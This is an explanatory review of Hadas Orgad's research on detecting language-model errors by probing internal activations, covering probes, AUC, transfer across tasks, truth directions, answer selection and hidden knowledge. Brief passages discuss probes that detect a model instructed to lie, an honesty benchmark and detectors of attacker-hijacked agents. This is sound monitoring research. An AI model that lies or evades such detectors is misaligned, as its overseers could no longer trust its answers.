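# Hadas Orgad on detecting language model errors from internal signals, and what this means for AI safety

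## Hadas Orgad's work and the idea of reading errors from inside a model

Hadas Orgad is a computer scientist who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Her best-known work is on language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model computes many intermediate numbers as it produces an answer, and in 2024 Orgad and six co-authors found that these numbers contain information about whether the answer is wrong. A small classifier can use this information to flag the answers most likely to be wrong.

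Orgad, Toker and colleagues published this result in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* in October 2024 and presented it in April 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The error signals they found are useful but depend on the task, so a detector that works on one kind of question may fail on another. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper published in February 2026 and presented at the ICML conference that year, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that the field should judge interpretability research by what it lets people do. In April 2026, Orgad, Wei and colleagues published *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, which studied harmful answers rather than errors. The three papers have seven, twelve and seven authors, so their ideas belong to the groups and not to Orgad alone.

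### From bias to errors

Orgad earned a bachelor's and a master's degree at the Technion in Israel and, by her own account, spent three and a half years at Microsoft, first in software engineering and later in research. She then did a doctorate at the Technion under Yonatan Belinkov, followed by a research fellowship at Harvard's Kempner Institute, with a postdoctoral award from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The Kempner Institute describes her long-term goal as developing interpretability and control techniques that make AI systems "fully transparent, trustworthy, and steerable".

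Orgad's early papers are about social bias, and they already compare what a model represents internally with how it behaves. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained RoBERTa, a language model, to predict people's occupations from short biographies. For each profession, they measured the gap between how often the model was right about women and how often it was right about men. They then measured how strongly that gap correlated with the share of women in the profession. The correlation was 0.76 after ordinary training and 0.32 after training on data with equal numbers of women and men in each profession, so the debiasing appeared to work.

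The improvement was mostly superficial. A separate classifier could still extract gender from the model's internal numbers almost as easily as before. When the researchers froze the model and retrained only its final classification layer on the original, unbalanced data, the correlation went back up to 0.70.

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, came closer to error detection. Alongside a text classifier they trained a "success detector", a second model that uses the classifier's internal representation of a text to predict whether the classifier will label it correctly. They used these predictions to adjust the classifier's training, not to catch errors. They reasoned that when success is easy to predict, the classifier is probably relying on a shortcut, such as a gendered word, and training should give that example less weight. On the occupation task, with a model called BERT, this lowered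 the correlation between gender gaps and the make-up of professions from 0.81 to 0.69, while accuracy fell from 86% to 83%. The hallucination study two years later had a different aim but used nearly the same method.

In between, Orgad and co-authors published several papers on image generators in which they changed the models' internals directly. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) changes what a generator produces by default when a prompt leaves a detail open, such as making roses red. The method alters 2.2% of the model's parameters in under a second, and it raised the share of images showing the wanted attribute from 10.5% to 88%. But an edit can also affect related prompts whose images should stay the same. For example, an edit meant to turn dogs green can turn some cats green too. On such prompts, the share of correct images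 fell from 90% to 68%.

### Tokens, activations and logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "The capital of Connecticut is", it produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

The model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers), which researchers call the token's activation or internal representation at that layer. The hallucination study used Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. These models have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. An answer of ten tokens therefore produces 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers, not counting those for the question.

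After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The model then outputs the most probable token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Logits are the obvious alternative to activations for detecting errors. A low probability for "Hartford" suggests that the answer may be wrong, and checking that probability doesn't require reading the earlier layers. Reading activations is worth the trouble only if they contain information about errors that the logits do not.

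### Probes and the AUC score

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts some property from it. In the hallucination study the property is whether the answer is correct, and the probe is a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation of one token at one layer. The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts this total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total z to a number between 0 and 1, and the result p is the probe's estimated probability that the answer is correct. For a toy activation with two numbers, h = (2, 1), and with w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so p is about 0.73.

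To train the probe, researchers collect many answers, mark each one right or wrong, and adjust w and b until p is high for the right answers and low for the wrong ones. The language model does not change. Keeping the probe this simple matters because a large classifier might learn to work out the answers itself, and its success would then reveal little about the language model.

The usual measure of such a detector is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers the scores 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The probe scores the correct answer higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

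AUC measures only how well the scores rank the answers. If all five scores were divided by ten, the AUC would still be 0.83, even though the probe would give its top answer only 9%. Someone who wants to act on a score also has to choose a threshold, which the AUC does not provide.

### Why every error counts as a hallucination

Researchers do not agree on what a hallucination is. The hallucination study cites a survey by Venkit and colleagues that found 31 frameworks for the term. Some people reserve it for invented facts, others for text that departs from a source document. Orgad and colleagues avoid the dispute by counting any error the model produces as a hallucination, including false facts, biased readings and failed reasoning.

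Their reason is that most definitions sort errors by how they look to a human reader, and those categories may not match differences in the model's computation. A fabricated date and a botched inference might look alike inside the model, or two fabricated dates might look quite different. So they mark the model's answers right or wrong and look for patterns in its activations that correlate with correctness. The tasks include trivia questions, questions that require combining several facts, and judgements about whether one sentence follows from another.

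This approach sensibly avoids assuming the conclusion, but it counts an answer as "correct" when it matches the dataset's answer key, so a lucky guess is correct and a good answer that the key omits may count as an error. Because every failure gets the same label, experiments have to determine whether there is one signal of error or many.

### Earlier claims about internal truth signals

The idea that models carry some record of their own reliability is older than Orgad's study. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, recorded what fraction were correct, and trained the model to predict that fraction from the question alone. They fine-tuned the entire model along with the new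 output, so this was not a probe in the sense above.

The largest model tested by Kadavath and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.86 on held-out trivia questions. The same predictor, trained only on trivia, scored 0.93 on arithmetic but 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage. Kadavath and colleagues reasonably called this partial generalisation.

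They also raised a problem that applies to every later detector, which is that the predictor might be learning how hard questions are in general rather than anything specific to the model. To check, they took two models with different training data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions only A got right and 0.41 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.48 on the questions only B got right and 0.41 on those only A got right. So only a small part of the signal was specific to the model.

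In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) concluded in *The Geometry of Truth* that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, meaning that a single direction in the space of activations separates true from false. Their evidence came from probes and from interventions on the activations.

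Together, these papers suggest that a truth direction found once might work everywhere. Orgad and colleagues build on the finding that models encode information about truth internally, but dispute that the encoding is universal. A practical detector also has to judge a model's own free-form answers, which differ from true-or-false statements written by a researcher.

### Three meanings of "the model knows"

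The titles of Kadavath's, Azaria's and Orgad's papers all use the word "know", which can stand for at least three claims: that a probe can read the information from the model's activations, that the model uses the information when it produces its answer, or, most ambitiously, that the model believes the answer is right or wrong. A successful probe establishes only the first claim.

Even that needs care, since the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with correctness, such as question difficulty or whether the model is recalling knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect recall, not whether the output is true. A detector built on either signal might still work well on familiar questions, but it would fail when the signal doesn't match correctness, for example when a model fluently recalls a popular misconception.

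To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes, because information can be readable even when the model relies on it little. In the gender experiment, gender stayed readable in RoBERTa after training on balanced data, but the occupation predictions depended on it much less. Retraining the last layer brought the dependence back. *The Birth of Bias* (2022), a study of gender bias in an older type of language model, concludes that removing bias from an internal representation helps only if that representation is causally linked to behaviour. In that model, altering the input representations did change the bias downstream, which supported a causal link. The 2026 position paper calls for the same kind of test, in which intervening on a component produces the predicted change and leaves unrelated behaviour alone.

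Belief is harder, because researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests honesty separately from accuracy, uses the working definition that a model holds a belief if its answers stay consistent across related questions. Larger models pass these consistency checks more often. This definition concerns a pattern across many answers, while a probe reads one activation from one answer. On the hallucination study's project page, Orgad and colleagues write that one result "hints that the LLM knows the right answer". That wording is suitably cautious, but the study's title overstates the evidence if "know" means belief.

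## Building an error detector and testing it on other tasks

Anyone who can read a model's activations can build the error detector in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. Orgad and colleagues tested it on the four Mistral and Llama 3 models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and on ten datasets. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies (who played a given role in a given film) mostly test recall of facts. Natural Questions and a second version of HotpotQA include passages to answer from. In Winobias and Winogrande, the model has to identify which person or thing a pronoun refers to, and in NLI it judges whether one sentence follows from another. Math consists of word problems, and in IMDB the model judges whether a film review is positive.

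### The procedure

1. Let the model answer freely. The prompt holds the question and at most a short instruction, and the model outputs its most probable token at each step. Only IMDB needed a worked example, because the models otherwise ignored the permitted labels.
2. Label each answer. It is correct if the answer key's entry appears in it before any wrong alternative. On Natural Questions this rule rejected too many good answers, so a language model did the marking.
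3. Drop the refusals, which are easy to recognise without a detector.
4. Locate the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital.
5. Record the activations at those tokens in every layer.
6. Train a logistic regression on 80% of the training questions, and use the other 20% to choose the layer.
7. Measure the AUC on separate test questions.

Most datasets supplied 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing. Math had only about 2,000 and 650.

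The fourth step, finding the exact answer tokens, is awkward. Orgad and colleagues define these as the tokens that, if modified, would change whether the answer is correct. When a task has a fixed set of possible answers, simple rules can find them. For open questions, the researchers first searched the response for the answer from the answer key. If it wasn't there, they asked Mistral-7b-instruct to extract the short answer from the response, trying up to five times, and discarded the question if that failed. In a separate check on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, each of the four models extracted the answer from its own output 95% to 99% of the time.

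A deployed detector has no answer key, so it would need a second model call to locate the answer in almost every open-ended response. That call takes far more computation than the probe. Using the key also leaves a small doubt about the results on open questions, because text matching located the correct answers while a language model located most of the wrong ones. If the two methods marked slightly different spans of text, a probe could pick up that difference. Orgad and colleagues used the key only to save computation, and the experiment would be cleaner without it.

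### Where the signal is

The choice of token matters a lot for some models and very little for others. The table gives AUCs for probes at three token positions, followed by the best AUC from any method that doesn't use a probe.

| Model and dataset | End of question | Last token | Exact answer | Best without a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
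| Mistral-7b-instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7b (base), TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8b (base), TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7b (base), NLI | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

On TriviaQA, training the error detector on the exact answer tokens instead of the last token raises its AUC by 0.14 for Mistral-7b-instruct but by only 0.02 for Llama-3-8b-instruct. A developer using the Llama model might reasonably skip the search for answer tokens.

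Orgad and colleagues also trained probes at every layer and at every token from the end of the question onwards. The signal is already strong just after the question. It weakens as the model starts to respond, peaks at the exact answer and rises again, less sharply, towards the end. Probes on middle and later layers usually work best. This pattern held for nearly all the datasets and models.

For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, a probe at the end of the question scores 0.76, so most of the detector's advantage over guessing is available before the model starts its answer. Such a probe can only pick up how likely the model is to get this question right, so Kadavath's worry about question difficulty applies here too. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, including Orgad's doctoral supervisor Belinkov, tested this directly in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained classifiers on activations for the question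 alone, taken either from the model that would answer it or from a different model. On standard evaluation, the model's own activations gave no advantage over the other model's.

### How often the probe beats simpler scores

The competing methods need no labelled training data, whereas the probe needs thousands of answers marked correct or incorrect. Most of these methods take the mean, minimum or maximum of the logits or probabilities, either over the whole response or over the exact answer tokens. Another, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true.

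Orgad and colleagues write that their probe "consistently outperforms all other baselines across the board". This is correct for the two instruction-tuned models and three datasets in their main comparison. Across all 40 combinations of model and dataset in the appendix, the probe at the last exact answer token leads in 37, ties in one and loses in two. The tie and one of the losses are on TriviaQA with the base models, where using the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens works as well as the probe or slightly better.

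The other loss, on NLI with base Mistral-7b, looks like an oddity. The mean logit of the answer tokens scores 0.93, but the mean probability of the same tokens scores 0.02, which would make it an almost perfect detector if its predictions were reversed. Measures this similar should not give opposite results, so the 0.93 probably reflects how this model formats its answers more than its confidence.

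Overall, the probe detects errors better than the simple scores do, and on some tasks the difference is large. On Winobias with Mistral-7b-instruct, the probe reaches 0.92, while the best simple score reaches 0.59. But when a base model answers TriviaQA questions, the simple probability is the better choice because it performs as well as the probe and needs no training.

### Training on one task and testing on another

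Orgad and colleagues got all of these results from probes trained and tested on the same kind of question. In real use, a detector will be applied to questions unlike its training data, so they also trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the other nine.

Probes tested on tasks they weren't trained on mostly had AUCs above 0.5, but they rarely beat a simple baseline that needs no training, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. When Orgad and colleagues subtracted this baseline's AUC from the probes' AUCs, most of the advantage disappeared.

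The exceptions mostly involve tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, which rely on recalled facts, and among Winobias, Winogrande and NLI, which rely on common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues concluded that truthfulness is "skill-specific" and involves several mechanisms rather than one. This grouping is plausible but doesn't fit every result. Probes trained on TriviaQA transferred to Math, but not the reverse, and the researchers could not explain why. The other three models also showed somewhat different patterns.

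Two choices in the experiment make transfer look better than a user would find it. The first is the measure, max(AUC, 1 − AUC). Suppose a probe trained on trivia has an AUC of 0.30 on mathematics, meaning that it usually ranks wrong answers above right ones. The formula turns 0.30 into 0.70. This is reasonable for testing whether the probe's direction carries any information about mathematics, because a consistently reversed ranking is still informative. But a user who did not know about the reversal would tend to trust wrong answers and reject right ones. Detecting the reversal requires marked answers from the new task, which transfer is supposed to make unnecessary. The formula also makes scores below 0.5 impossible, so a score above 0.5 is very weak evidence of transfer.

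The second choice was to place the probe at the token and layer that worked best on each test dataset. Finding these also requires marked answers from the new task. Transfer was weak even with both advantages, so the practical warning is well supported.

Their explanation for the remaining transfer is less well supported. They suggest that it comes from information already present in the logits, because the probe and the logits perform about equally well. But two detectors can have the same AUC and flag different answers. Combining them would show whether the probe adds information beyond the logits.

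### Is there a shared truth direction?

A model may have a general truth signal even if a probe transfers poorly to other tasks, because a probe trained on one dataset may miss that signal. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that such probes overfit accidental patterns in their training data. In *Truth is Universal*, presented in December 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler give a specific account of how this can happen.

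Probes trained on statements such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany" are known to fail on negated statements such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". Bürger and colleagues found two relevant directions in the activations. One separates true from false statements in general, while the other also separates them but flips when the statement contains a negation.

A toy example with two numbers per activation shows the effect. Suppose true affirmative statements lie at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2). Negation flips the sign of the second number, so true negated statements lie at (1, −2) and false ones at (−1, 2). The first number is positive for all true statements and negative for all false ones. Among affirmative statements the second number is too, so a probe trained only on those might add the two numbers. It would then score true affirmative statements 3 and false ones −3, separating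 them perfectly. But it would score true negated statements −1 and false ones 1, getting all of them wrong. Training on both kinds of statement would show that only the first number is reliable.

Bürger and colleagues used the general direction to build a detector, which classified simple lies with 95% accuracy and more realistic ones with 82%. Bürger's summary on the Alignment Forum gives the accuracy on realistic lies as 95% instead, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. The models had up to 13 billion parameters. In the discussion below the summary, Bürger accepts that the general direction might be a combination of other features, and that it would take many more tests on unfamiliar data to be confident.

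These results conflict with Orgad's less than the titles suggest. A model instructed to lie may well have the correct answer available internally, while a model that makes an honest error may not have it at all. A general direction for true statements could therefore exist and still be poor at detecting arithmetic errors. Orgad and colleagues cite Bürger's work as a reason to train on more varied data.

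*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, October 2026) supports Orgad's view that error signals are skill-specific, though only for models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. For each of three benchmarks, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones. They then measured the cosine similarity between the directions, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. In two of the three models, every similarity was below 0.15 in absolute value, while the third showed partial alignment. The direction for school science questions carried over to related subjects but not to TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. The paper also reports large gains over probability scores, but these deserve little weight because it is now listed under the title *Do Hidden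 States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

On present evidence, a shared direction for simple statements is credible, and a single detector for every kind of error is not.

### What later tests changed

In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) built a detector, ACT-ViT, that doesn't need to search for answer tokens. It takes in the activations from all layers and tokens at once and treats them like the pixels of an image. On TriviaQA it reached an AUC of 0.84 for Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.86 for Llama-3-8b-instruct, close to Orgad's 0.85 and 0.83 at the exact answer. It also adapts to differences between models, whose best probe positions varied widely. Using Mistral's best position on the Llama model or on Qwen2.5-7B lowered AUC by about 0.07.

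ACT-ViT's transfer results are weaker than they first appear. Bar-Shalom and colleagues held out one combination of model and dataset at a time and trained on the other 14. The detector beat the best probability score in 13 of 15 cases, by 0.37 for Mistral on IMDB. However, the training data still included the other two models' answers to the held-out dataset, so the task was not really new. The probability scores were also computed over whole responses. Orgad's simple score on the exact answer tokens already reaches 0.87 for Mistral on IMDB, which would cut the lead there to about 0.07. ACT-ViT therefore reduces the transfer problem but doesn't solve it, and the three models tested again had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

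Two other studies found weaknesses that a good average can hide. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which judged template sentences with up to 83% accuracy on Llama 2-7b. When they trained and tested the same design on the models' own answers to TriviaQA questions, average accuracy fell to between 56% and 59%. Part of the drop comes from how they chose the questions. They asked each one ten times and kept those that the model answered correctly about half the time, so recognising hard questions wouldn't help a probe. This makes their test stricter than Orgad's. But they used two older models and read only the last token, so the result doesn't show that a probe at the exact answer would do as badly. It does confirm that a probe's success on prewritten statements is poor evidence that it will work on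 a model's own answers.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* separates errors by their cause. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together, and it uses the same association when it correctly says that he studied there. Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than for the average correct answer. For Llama 3 8B, detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on associated errors and between 0.86 and 0.93 on other errors.

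The overall AUC can hide this gap because it averages over all the wrong answers. In their data, Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others. If the typical scores for the two groups are 0.59 and 0.90, the combined AUC would be about 0.85, even though the detector would do little better than chance on the associated errors, which are about one in six. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about, and 1% of answers about the least popular. The detector's weakness on these errors appears within a single task, so it adds to Orgad's warning about transfer between tasks. Cheang and colleagues tested only a Llama and a Mistral model of the usual size.

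Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, went furthest beyond Orgad's setting. They scored individual names, dates and citations in multi-paragraph answers, and they included Llama-3.3-70B, which is roughly nine times the size of Orgad's largest model. An AI model with web search supplied the labels, which agreed with a human annotator's on 84% of a sample of 50.

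On long factual answers from the 70B model, a linear probe scored 0.87, while the best uncertainty-based score reached 0.71. A version that also trains small additions to the language model's own weights scored 0.90. So the method works on long text and on a larger model, two cases that Orgad and colleagues had left open. Its advantage over simple scores may grow with model size, though two models are too few to establish a trend. On TriviaQA, entropy (a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are) scored 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92 for the 8B model, but for the 70B model entropy scored 0.84 and the probe 0.95.

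Obeso and colleagues also report the best evidence against strict skill-specificity. They trained their probes on factual text and trivia but no mathematics, and on a set of mathematics problems the linear probe still scored 0.86 for the 70B model, against 0.79 for the best alternative. Some of this may come from length, because they scored each solution by its most suspicious token, and longer solutions offer more chances for a high score and tend to go with harder problems. Even so, the probe succeeded on an unfamiliar task, which fits Orgad's odd finding that trivia probes transfer to Math.

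Probes transferred well only from long answers to short ones. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 in AUC on short ones, while probes trained on short answers did about 0.10 worse on long text than probes trained for it. Trivia labels are easier to collect, but they therefore can't replace long-form labels. Token position also matters in long text. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites a result by Snel and Oh that entropy detects the first token of a hallucinated passage with an AUC near 0.8, but is close to chance on the tokens after it. Activations may not be the best source for detecting errors. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025), a detector that used only attention, the model's weighting of earlier tokens, beat activation probes at finding unsupported tokens in summaries and document-based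 answers.

None of these detectors is close to reliable on long text. The best probe from Obeso and colleagues caught 72% of the names, dates and citations that the 70B model fabricated, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. The researchers judge this insufficient for deployment.

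## What to do when the detector signals an error

An error detector outputs a score, and a developer has to decide how the system should respond to it. The appendix to *LLMs Know More Than They Show* suggests several options. The system can warn the user, look up outside information and answer again, or sample more answers and keep the one the detector rates most likely to be correct. A developer can also change the model's activations or weights. Orgad and colleagues tested only resampling, so the rest of this guidance is untested.

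### When to warn the user

A good AUC is not enough to decide when to warn, because most warnings can still be false if errors are rare. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. The detector catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 20% of the correct answers. It raises 40 correct warnings and 190 false ones, so only 17% of its warnings are justified. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, this detector would have an AUC of about 0.88, higher than Orgad's probes reached on TriviaQA.

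The false alarms outnumber the real ones because correct answers are much more common than errors. Mistral-7b-instruct gets 37% of TriviaQA questions wrong, so in 1,000 questions the same detector would raise 296 real alarms and 126 false ones. So a detector can do well on a hard benchmark and still annoy people who mostly ask easy questions. The problem gets worse as models improve and their errors become rarer.

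A stricter threshold helps only partly. With the same bell curves, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of correct answers would raise about 26 real alarms and 48 false ones, and miss nearly half the errors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar figures for detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector with an AUC of 0.88 raised about 12 false alerts for every real one when 2% of cases were attacks.

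In the invented example, someone has to check about six flagged answers to find one error. That seems reasonable for drug doses but not for pub trivia, where an error does less harm. An answer without a warning is very likely correct, since only 10 of the 770 unflagged answers are wrong. In a proof of concept, Obeso and colleagues went further and had the system decline to answer when the probe flagged an error. Every false alarm then withholds a correct answer from the user.

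### Repeated errors and scattered errors

The best response also depends on the kind of error. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to predict that pattern from the model's activations for a single answer, generated by always picking the most probable token ("greedy decoding"). The AUC ranges below cover the four models on TriviaQA.

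| Pattern | What the 30 samples look like | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | The model declines at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | At least half are right | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | At least half give the same wrong answer | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer appear about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers appear | 0.84–0.90 |

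"LLMs Know More Than They Show" sorts errors by how the model answers when asked the same question repeatedly. The categories can overlap, and together they cover 96% of Mistral-7b-instruct's errors on TriviaQA. The paper's appendix recommends retrieval or resampling for consistently incorrect answers. If the model usually gets the question right, the appendix recommends changing the activations to make the correct answer more likely.

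The probe is weakest when a model keeps repeating one answer, which is when a developer needs it most. Sampling a few answers is enough to reveal that a model's answers vary, but 30 identical answers look the same whether they are right or wrong.

The scores for consistently incorrect answers are much higher on Winobias (0.79 to 0.90) and Math (0.69 to 0.91) than on TriviaQA. On Winobias this is probably because there are so few possible answers. If nearly every question is answered either consistently right or consistently wrong, identifying one group also identifies the other, and for three of the four models the scores for the two groups are within 0.01 of each other. On TriviaQA the probe has the harder task of separating repeated errors from both correct answers and scattered errors, so it may still be able to distinguish repeated errors from correct answers despite a score of 0.59.

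Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested whether detectors can catch errors that a model repeats when sampled again. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset separated these errors from correct answers with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 for other errors. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies, did no better than guessing on most of the self-consistent errors. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones.

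To catch these errors, they ran the answer through a second model and combined a probe on its activations with the original probe. This raised the AUCs on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. It works because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model checked a 7-billion-parameter one, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's activations. So for self-consistent errors, checking the answer with a second model may help more than further examining the model that produced it.

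Training the model to refuse has the same problem. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, models learned to refuse on only 33% of associated errors, such as saying Obama was born in Chicago, compared with 82% of other errors.

### Letting the probe choose an answer

In the resampling experiment, Orgad and colleagues used the probe to score 30 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. They compared this method with greedy decoding and with a majority vote among the 30 answers. The table gives the share of questions each method answered correctly, in the order greedy / majority / probe.

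| Model | TriviaQA | Math | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.63 / 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.57 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Mistral-7b (base) | 0.63 / 0.65 / 0.62 | 0.25 / 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.62 / 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | 0.69 / 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8b (base) | 0.66 / 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.30 / 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.66 / 0.84 |

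The probe beats the majority vote in nine of the twelve cases, ties in two and loses in one. The gains are often large on Math and Winobias but small on TriviaQA, where base Mistral-7b gains nothing. A majority vote needs no training data and no access to activations, so it is usually the more sensible choice for trivia.

The overall scores compare the probe and the majority vote more fairly than the results by error type, which look more dramatic. On TriviaQA questions where Mistral-7b-instruct mostly repeats one wrong answer but gives the right one at least once, the probe scores 0.53 and the majority vote scores zero. The vote has to score zero because a question enters this category only if one wrong answer fills at least half the samples. Sorting questions this way also favors the vote on those the model mostly gets right, where the vote scores 0.99 and the probe scores 0.89.

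The probe also brings large gains on E2, the subtype of "many answers" in which the right answer appears at least once among the samples. On these questions in TriviaQA, it raises Mistral-7b-instruct's accuracy from 0.23 with greedy decoding to 0.56. The main text attributes these gains to E1, but that must be a slip, since E1 contains the questions for which no sample is correct, and the probe scores zero on them.

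### Does the model know the answer?

In one of the study's examples, Mistral-7b-instruct was asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once. A majority vote returns Caerleon, but using the probe to select an answer returned Blaenavon.

Cases like this are the basis for the hint on the study's project page that the model knows the right answer. The example rules out the possibility that the probe only recognises hard questions, because such a probe would have no basis for ranking one answer above another to the same question.

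However, the probe only had to choose between two answers, so it could have picked "Blaenavon" just by recognising that Caerleon was wrong. The right answer also had to be among the samples. If the model has a 1 in 30 chance of giving it, a fresh set of 30 samples would miss it about 36% of the time, and the probe could not then select it. Orgad and colleagues picked this example from the probe's successes, and on questions of this type it fails nearly half the time.

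A good probe score may not depend on stored knowledge. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) finds that when a model has the relevant fact, signals of correctness mostly come from information flowing from the question to the answer, but when the model lacks the fact, they tend to come from patterns in the answer itself.

Orgad and colleagues describe answer selection as a diagnostic tool and say they are not proposing it as a way to reduce errors, but in their appendix they recommend it for consistently incorrect answers. They conjecture, without testing it, that models give wrong answers despite encoding the right ones because training rewards likely text, and this overrides whatever favours the truth.

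Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined the step where a model picks the first token of its answer. In many failures, they could decode the correct token from the middle layers even though the model output a different one. They then changed the final activation to give the correct token as much support as it typically has in successful answers. In most of the models, this corrected the first token in the majority of failures.

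Most of the full answers were still wrong, so a model can have the right first token available without having the whole answer. Removing the part of the activation associated with common tokens rarely recovered the right one. This counts against a simple version of Orgad's conjecture, in which models choose common words over true ones, but likelihood in context could still matter. The main edit also requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it can't be used to fix errors.

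### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea into something measurable. Orgad is the third of the eight authors. They define knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring answers:

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. K rose to 0.625 when they asked the model whether each answer was true, and to 1 when they used a linear probe.

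By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a significantly higher average K than every score based on the model's output probabilities. The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was missing. The probe beat all three output-based scores for every model and type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

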